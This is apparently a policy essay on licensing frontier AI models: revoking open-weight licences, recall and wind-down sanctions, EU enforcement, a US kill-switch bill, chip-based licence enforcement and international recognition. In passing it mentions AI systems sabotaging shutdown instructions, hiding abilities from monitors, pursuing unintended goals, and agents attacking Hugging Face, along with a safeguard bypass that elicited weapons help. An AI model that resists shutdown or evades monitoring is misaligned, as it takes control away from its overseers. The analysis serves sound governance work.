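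A draft of SB 1000 would have required developers to end the licences of customers who broke the labelling rules. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs opposed it, arguing that open-source licences are irrevocable by design so that people can safely build on each other's work. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that some of these licences already end automatically when a user breaks them, and that others let a distributor add terms. He also thought the argument was irrelevant because the widely used AI systems were not open source.

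Kühn is probably right about the legal mechanics, but even a valid termination does little once copies have spread to people the developer can't identify. The final law lets the developer send a notice instead of ending the licence. This is more realistic, but the developer still needs to know whom to notify.

From January 2027, California will prohibit sites that offer model weights for download from knowingly providing a system that fails to label its output as the Act requires. This lets the state regulate a few visible companies instead of countless users. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* warns that sites may respond with crude filters or by blocking Californians, because the rule has no minimum size and users can strip the labelling out of any open-weight model. Determined users can also share weights directly with each other.

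A licensing authority deciding whether to allow open release should therefore test the model with its safeguards removed, and should not count the licence terms as a safeguard. If the model without safeguards adds little to what dangerous people can already do, the benefits of openness are a good reason to approve the release. If it would help them kill many people, the authority should allow only access that the developer can cut off, because a human-review clause won't stop them.

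## Suspending or withdrawing a licence already relied on

If an authority allows only releases that the developer can cut off, it can later order the developer to cut one off. That order would also affect customers who had obeyed every rule, so the authority needs milder sanctions and a plan for when they are not enough.

### From a corrective order to a recall

Suppose the AI Commissioner finds that Aldwick has broken a condition of its licence. Eastmere Hospital's chatbot runs on Aldwick's model, and neither the hospital nor Tarnside has done anything wrong.

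| Sanction | What Aldwick must do | Effect on Eastmere |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective order | Fix the fault by a deadline | The chatbot keeps running, but its answers may change |
| Fine | Pay | None directly, though prices may rise |
| Suspension | Stop supplying the model until the Commissioner is satisfied | The chatbot stops and may come back |
| Revocation | Stop supplying the model unless it wins a new licence | Tarnside must rebuild the chatbot on another model |
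| Recall | Also disable copies it has already supplied | Eastmere loses even a copy on its own computers |

The Commissioner can avoid disrupting most customers by acting against the company that caused the problem. If only Tarnside's retrained version is dangerous, Aldwick can block that version. If Eastmere stops having nurses check the answers, the Commissioner can fine the hospital or bar it from using the chatbot for treatment advice, provided the law gives the Commissioner power over deployers.

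### The chatbot stops overnight

Suppose testers find a way to make Aldwick's model help with biological weapons. The Commissioner suspends the licence at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and Aldwick switches the model off within the hour.

Answering the chatbot's 2,000 daily questions by phone, at four minutes each, would take nurses 133 hours a day, or about 17 eight-hour shifts. But if only 5% of the questions are urgent, one nurse could answer those in under seven hours. A hospital could therefore cope if it had planned how to sort the calls. Without a plan, a bleeding patient might wait behind someone asking about parking.

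Tarnside could move the chatbot to another model. Repeating the training on nursing advice would cost about as much as the original $83, but checking that the new version gives safe advice could take weeks.

An immediate cut-off makes sense when any user could cause a catastrophe at any time. American regulators similarly grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, but let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. Airlines that had broken no rule could not carry passengers in the plane for 20 months. Boeing set aside more than $8 billion in 2019 to compensate its customers. Eastmere's compensation would depend on its contract with Tarnside, and software contracts often limit such claims.

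A wind-down period would let existing customers keep the model for, say, 30 days while Aldwick took no new customers. British insurance law makes this easy by treating the sale of new policies and the performance of old ones as separate permissions, so a regulator can stop an insurer from selling policies while letting it continue to pay claims. Under the EU's AI Act, if a verifier (a "notified body") loses its designation, its certificates can stay valid for nine months, provided that the national authority confirms the products pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them.

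A 30-day wind-down would give Tarnside time to test a replacement, but it would also give a terrorist with an account continued access during that time. It is therefore much better suited to failings such as a late audit than to the weapons problem.

The Commissioner could also end public access but let vetted customers continue under restrictions. Eastmere would not qualify automatically, because any patient can type a question into its chatbot. Tarnside might have to block everything except questions about surgery and record attempts to get around this. If the fault were bad advice about blood thinners, hospitals should instead stop first while law firms carry on.

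For the weapons problem, the best response is probably to cut off public access immediately and give vetted customers a short, restricted period to move. The licence could also require Aldwick to keep an older approved model ready as a fallback. This is technically practical, since Anthropic already does something similar: when Fable 5's safety filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A fallback would not help if the older model had the same fault.

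### What Anthropic's customers lost in June

The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, under the export controls described earlier, shows how abruptly customers can lose access without a wind-down period. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic disabled both models the same day, and described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

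Fable's users waited 19 days, until 1 July, to regain access. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still had no firm date on 30 June, when Anthropic promised to restore their access "as quickly as possible". Users on several subscription plans could at first use only half their weekly allowance on Fable. Some of Mythos's partners, in the United States and abroad, were still waiting for access on 30 June.

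Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Its complaint claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. The court therefore never decided whether a customer's contract gives it any protection against such an order.

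The events of June were a fairly mild test, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. It would be much worse for a hospital to lose a model it had used for two years. Even so, SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* describes widespread disruption and quotes an executive, Chris Newton-Smith, as saying that businesses have rarely stress-tested their dependence on a few AI providers.

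The law firm Steptoe concludes that nothing critical should depend on a single model. This is good advice, but Tarnside would have to test two models and retest both after every update. The second model should come from a different developer, since the authority might suspend Aldwick's licence for its whole range.

### What the European Commission can do after release

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission lists powers to demand information, evaluate a model, require safety measures, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

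In the Act, "withdrawal" of an AI system means stopping its further supply, and "recall" means taking it out of use after customers have it. The two have much the same effect for a model that customers rent, because the developer supplies every answer. Their effects differ for a model that Eastmere runs itself. Neither can retrieve weights that a developer has published.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores its "request" to withdraw a model. But Aldwick's revenue is about $4 billion a year, so the maximum fine would be about $120 million, or 11 days' revenue. If it made $1 billion a year in Europe, Aldwick might be tempted to pay the fine and keep selling there, though it would risk another fine.

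The Commission plans to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". In a later structured dialogue, a provider can offer to fix a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that commitment legally binding (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). This would suit Eastmere because the model would stay available while Aldwick fixed it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission does not seem to have fined a provider or recalled a model by early December.

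Fines may also come slowly. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft procedure that would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Eastmere would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to shut a model down. It would cover an AI system only if training it took more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

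At the prices used earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. The bill would therefore cover the model made by Corrie, the hypothetical developer just below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the model earned enough. But because the bill's threshold is set in dollars, Corrie's model could fall outside the law if the price of computing halved, even though the model would be no safer.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing answers, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order these steps only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

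- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

This trigger would let the Secretary act early on some dangers but only late on others. In the biological weapons example, the Secretary would have to wait for an attack, because discovering a weakness does not count as an incident. The bypass that led to the June controls would probably not have counted either. But a model that hid one harmless action from its monitors might count, since only the second kind of incident requires a minimum level of harm.

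The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The request would not pause the order. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, nearly twice Aldwick's daily revenue, so Aldwick would have a much stronger reason to comply than under the EU's fines.

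Customers get less protection. The developer would have to tell them about an order "to the extent practicable", but the bill gives Eastmere no notice period, no compensation and no right of its own to seek review. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and slower measures, such as moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. Congress should make the backup compulsory for uses like Eastmere's. It should also set an expiry date for shutdown orders, which could last indefinitely under this bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day orders.

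Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants this Congress to pass it before the next one meets in January.

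A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave companies in control of the kill switch. On 16 September, Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). The House bill's thresholds would exempt a small maker of such software, but they would not keep its product running if the government shut down the model it runs on.

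Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

### Finding developers without a licence

A suspension works only if the developer obeys it. Cloud companies could help catch developers who don't, because they know who is paying, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Training a model with 10^26 operations would occupy 20,000 chips for nearly five months. A cloud company would almost certainly notice that, and could ask to see a training licence before the training started. If a developer split the work between five cloud companies, the authority would have to combine their reports.

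Cloud checks are much worse at finding unlicensed use. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If each of Eastmere's 2,000 daily answers has 500 tokens and the model has 200 billion parameters, the total is:

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 2,000 × 500 = 4 × 10^17 operations a day

One chip at the speed assumed earlier could do that in 17 minutes, although the hospital would need several chips to hold the model. The hospital's bill would be too small to draw anyone's attention.

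These checks need little new technology, but the law is less advanced. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. The Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

A more ambitious proposal would build the licence check into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor. The second processor would monitor everything going in and out of the chip. It could block any computation above a set size that lacked a valid, unexpired licence, which it would check cryptographically. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

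The same device could keep a model's weights encrypted so that they would run only on approved chips with the safeguards in place. Eastmere could then run Aldwick's model in its own building, as it could an open-weight model, but could not copy Aldwick's model or remove its filters.

This is a design for future chips, so a regulator could not order it now. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they list several unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to compromise on security. The enclosure might have to resist attacks by governments. Chips already in use lack the device, so a developer could avoid the check for years by using older hardware.

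### The danger of a remote off-switch

To keep the devices secure and their rules current, Petrie and colleagues suggest blocking any chip that has not installed an update within, for example, three months. The authority issuing updates could therefore shut chips down by withholding them. If the chips' deadlines were spread evenly, half would stop within 45 days and all of them within 90. This would be a crude wind-down, but the authority could make the cut-off almost immediate by shortening the interval to a day.

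A single holder of that power could stop far more than one dangerous model. A president could threaten the data centres of a company that had criticised the government, and a thief who stole the authority's keys might do the same. A mistake in an update could disable hospitals in several countries at once. The disclosure and court review that the Center for American Progress wants for restrictions on models matter even more for hardware, because an unlawful order would take effect on the chips before a judge could review it.

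Petrie and colleagues would let different groups control the rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Suppose five authorities share control and any three can act. A deadlock shuts the chips down if three must agree to renew a licence, but leaves a dangerous model running if three must agree to stop the chips. For ordinary uses like Eastmere's, it seems better to require agreement to stop the chips, and to require agreement to renew only for the largest training runs.

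The proposal's possible rules also include "irrevocably allowed workloads", which nobody could later forbid. Such a rule could guarantee that small, ordinary computations keep running whatever happens to the authority. But a chip cannot easily distinguish a hospital chatbot from a small model that helps someone make a weapon, so the guarantee would protect both.

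## Recognising licences across borders

A model would normally be licensed in one country but used in many. Suppose the United States had a licensing law and its authority licensed Aldwick's model, and Eastmere, now a British hospital, wanted to use it. Britain would have to decide whether the American approval was good enough for British patients, even though British officials hadn't run the tests and couldn't discipline the people who had.

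### Three ways to treat a foreign licence

Britain could ignore the American licence and make Aldwick apply again. This would give Britain full control, but if 20 countries did the same, each would need testers who could judge a frontier model. Aldwick might also have to give 20 authorities access to its weights, which would create more opportunities for theft. A safe model would also be more likely to be refused somewhere. If each authority had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, and their mistakes were unrelated, the chance of all 20 approving it would be 0.95^20, or about 36%.

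Britain and the United States could recognise each other's licences. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of China, which accepts other countries' airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, goes further and forbids countries from repeating each other's tests.

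With mutual recognition, one careless authority can let a dangerous model into every participating country. Suppose a developer could apply to 20 authorities and needed only one approval. If each authority independently had a 10% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance that at least one would miss it would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This estimate is too high, because real authorities would share many of the same tests and make many of the same mistakes.

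Aviation discourages this kind of shopping around by having the manufacturer's home country certify the design first. Other countries depend heavily on that country's judgement. Many had relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after the second crash China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. A country that recognises foreign AI licences should keep the power to suspend a model within its own borders.

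Recognition also works badly if two countries regulate different things. Schwab and colleagues found that almost all of the 20 jurisdictions they studied cover the same four subjects in similar terms, but their definitions differ widely. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model itself and add a numerical trigger. Singapore's definition depends only on the type of content a model produces. A model could therefore need approval in one country and fall outside the rules in another.

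The remaining option is for an international body to certify each country's licensing system. Britain could then accept an American licence because the body had checked how the American authority works.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would develop minimum standards with national regulators and companies. It would then check whether each country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to license and inspect the companies.

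One possible standard would require a country to license models that take more than 10^24 operations to train, companies that train with large amounts of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to refuse service to unlicensed developers. At the prices used earlier, 10^24 operations cost about $1.4 million, so this threshold would now cover many small firms. According to the paper, the threshold would need to change over time.

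The closest model is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits how well each state supervises aviation and publishes the results. ICAO does not punish a state that falls short, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can ban that state's airlines from operating in the United States. In shipping, ports can similarly detain or turn away ships from countries that fail to meet international standards.

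Countries with few AI experts could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, though they would still have to impose any penalties themselves. The IAIO could also help them build their own regulators. In aviation, after a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train people there.

Leaving inspections to national regulators also helps protect trade secrets, because international staff would not need to see how Aldwick trains its models. But changing a standard could still reveal a secret. If an American company finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO should lower its threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, but explaining why could alert foreign rivals to the discovery. Trager and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which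 restricts intelligence from governments to a few staff who must sign non-disclosure agreements. A government could also recommend a new standard without explaining it, but other governments would have less reason to agree.

### The trade penalties

Countries could enforce the scheme by refusing to import AI products, or goods made with AI, from places without IAIO certification. They could also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to those places.

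If Britain were certified and one of Aldwick's rivals trained its model in a country that wasn't, Tarnside could not build a hospital chatbot on that model and sell it in Britain. Read literally, the import rule might also keep out a car whose manufacturer had used the model to design the brakes. Customs officers could hardly check this, since they can't tell from a car which model its engineers used.

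In a stronger version, a country would have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. If Britain continued to buy from uncertified countries, other members would have to treat Britain as uncertified too. Governments usually find it hard to punish a trading partner, because each hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule, punishment would happen by default, and a government that wanted to prevent it would have to persuade the others. But if one or two very large markets left, the remaining members might drop the rule rather than lose the trade.

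Trager and colleagues think the restrictions could comply with World Trade Organization rules, which have exceptions for safety and national security. A restriction may have to pass a "necessity test". The result depends on how important the restriction's aim is, how much the restriction contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. A ban on the dangerous model itself would probably do well on this test, but a ban on cars designed with the model would do much worse, because banning the model would be an obvious milder measure.

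The record of older schemes is encouraging but not conclusive. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year that countries agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But engines, radar and training also improved greatly over that period. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering, reported that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Outside assessment can therefore accompany changes in national rules, but the compliance figures don't measure whether criminals launder less money.

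A more immediate difficulty is that the United States still has no domestic licensing law or anything close to one, though the proposal assumed leading AI countries soon would. If the IAIO existed today, it would have no American licensing system to certify. Its members would have to give up American models or ignore their own rules, and almost all would surely ignore the rules.

The paper's fallback is a club of like-minded countries that agree standards among themselves and admit other countries later. A club could start sooner and its members would share secrets more readily, but countries that had no say in the rules would be less willing to follow them.

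### The Millennium Project's UN agency

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) also proposes international certification of national licensing, by a new UN agency and only for non-military AGI. A developer would have to prove that its system was safe and aligned with recognised values, and authorised third parties would make unannounced inspections. The plan refers both to certifying each country's licensing procedures and to certifying "a national license". Certifying every licence, rather than each country's procedures, would amount to a second licensing decision and add delay.

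The project developed the plan with an online survey in November and December 2023. It recruited people through its own national branches and contacts. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men. About 39% of participants came from Europe and 3% from Africa. They included AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, as well as futurists, consultants, lawyers and two science fiction writers.

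Participants rated how effective five models of global governance would be:

| Model | Rated high or very high by | Published share |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, helped by specialised AI systems | 90 of 179 | 51% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some tasks to other international bodies | 85 of 184 | 47% |
| AGI that nobody owns, emerging from the work of many developers | 84 of 187 | 45% |
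| The most powerful chips in a few centres under international supervision | 75 of 180 | 42% |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for AGI and other AI | 78 of 190 | 41% |

These results are very weak evidence for preferring the UN agency to its rivals. It finished one respondent ahead of AGI that nobody owns, which is close to the opposite approach. In a separate question about design, 70% of respondents rated a human and automatic off-switch at least 9 out of 10, but only 39% rated national licensing procedures that highly.

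The panel also can't show what AI experts in general think. People who accept an invitation from an organisation that promotes global governance may favour it more than other experts do, and inviting more people in the same way would not remove that bias. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, is listed as a participant. Participants could also read each other's comments and change their answers until the deadline, so the ratings were not independent.

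A panel like this is more useful for collecting ideas and objections. Several participants pointed out that international bodies had struggled to control land mines and nuclear weapons, even though inspectors can see and count them. One expected AGI to come first from unregulated military research, which this plan would not cover. Another thought compulsory registration would drive developers into secrecy, and suggested giving those who volunteered for monitoring early access to the best chips.

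The project has since added preliminary steps to take before creating the agency. In *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn calls for a session of the UN General Assembly to agree on an observatory for AGI research, an international certification system and a framework convention. The Assembly would also commission a study of whether a UN agency is feasible. Glenn still urges people to ask their parliaments to begin work on national licensing, and wants all this done within three years.

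### Chips as the reward for joining

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards and monitor compliance. Unlike the IAIO, it would monitor companies and data centres directly, and might eventually inspect them. To persuade countries to join, a separate "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country without a certified system for regulating frontier AI.

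The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept the IAEA's safeguards. Belfield argues that chips are a good equivalent to nuclear material because only a few companies, in the United States and allied countries, can make them. Chips are also hard to stockpile, since new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A country that lost its certificate would therefore feel the effect within a few years, even if it kept all its existing chips.

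Belfield would build the system gradually. Chip companies would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies. Auditors would then make random checks. Later generations of chips could help prove their location by answering a coded signal, because a chip that smugglers had moved further away would take slightly longer to reply. Members would not withhold chips from non-member countries until after these steps.

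Restricting chip exports is easier to enforce than banning goods made with AI, because a shipment of chips is physical and has a known buyer. But it puts little pressure on a country that only rents models. Eastmere's chatbot could run entirely in an American data centre, so Britain could stay outside the agreement without affecting the hospital. The members would also have to restrict remote access, and patients would then lose the service because of their government's decision.

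Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would also encourage smuggling and give countries a reason to develop their own chips or find ways to train with fewer. It could also seem unfair, since only some countries would be allowed to have a powerful technology. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. An agency without China could not reassure its members about Chinese models, although China could get better chips if it accepted verification.

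The proposal assumes that greater capability will continue to depend heavily on more compute. If developers find methods that need much less compute, or distil other companies' models, losing access to the newest chips will matter less. The agreement also depends on the United States taking part. The US currently controls much of the chip supply but has no licensing system to certify.

### Countries without a frontier developer

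Most countries don't make advanced chips, so they can't restrict exports of them. They still have the power over local deployers described earlier, and Hacker and colleagues expect it to be fairly easy to use because the market for AI products should contain many small firms, unlike the market for frontier models. Firms that follow the rules would then have a reason to report competitors that don't, and regulators would compete with fewer rich companies for technical staff.

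This works for Eastmere, which cannot move its patients abroad to avoid a British rule. For faults in the underlying model, Hacker and colleagues recommend that countries form coalitions in international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote. A coalition of small countries could have real influence, particularly because the EU's AI Act treats meeting certain official standards as evidence of compliance with the law.

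Jonathan Reynolds, the UK business secretary, is much less confident about national rules. On 6 December 2026 he told the BBC that Britain might regulate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. Corbett (2026) quotes him in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* as saying that removing the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law.

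The worry about access has some basis. In the Centre for the Governance of AI figures cited earlier, the share of model releases that developers delayed or withheld was four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain, perhaps because of the EU's stricter rules. A British licence could have a larger effect, because developers would have to wait for a decision and would lose less by staying out of Britain's smaller market.

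Officials also fear that creating a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. The institute has no legal right to that access, so a developer annoyed by a new law could stop cooperating. But this is also an argument for a law, because if Britain can test models only while it promises not to regulate them, the developers effectively have a veto over British policy.

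China already makes companies test many public AI services and file them with the authorities before launch, so Reynolds's claim that no country could pass such a law alone is too strong. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, replies that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Britons can also lose access to AI without such a law, as they did in June when an American export order cut them off from Fable 5.

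Whether developers would leave depends largely on what the law required. If Aldwick earned $160 million a year in Britain, it would be unlikely to give that up to avoid $5 million of tests. But it might well hold back a model if the tests took six months. Britain could reduce that risk by accepting reliable test results from other countries and repeating only the tests whose results it doubted. Aldwick would then have little extra work, and the institute could spend its time on the newest dangers.

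### The Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking an international agreement first. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

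According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the deal, to be known as the Manchester Compact, would ask countries to make sure that people can step in, that incidents are reported and that outsiders check whether models are safe. Agreeing on these would be useful, but it would not create a licence or a body to certify national systems. G20 declarations also aren't legally binding.

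The G20 is still a sensible place to start because both the United States and China belong to it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both countries' support. Getting them to agree on a general principle will be much easier than getting either to accept the other's test results. The AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", so governments may not yet know which tests deserve recognition.

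Countries could share incident reports before they recognise each other's licences, because a country can benefit from hearing that a model has failed without trusting a foreign regulator's judgement. If a hospital in Seoul found Aldwick's model giving dangerous advice about blood thinners, a shared reporting system could warn Eastmere the same day, and Eastmere could switch off that function while British officials decided what to do.
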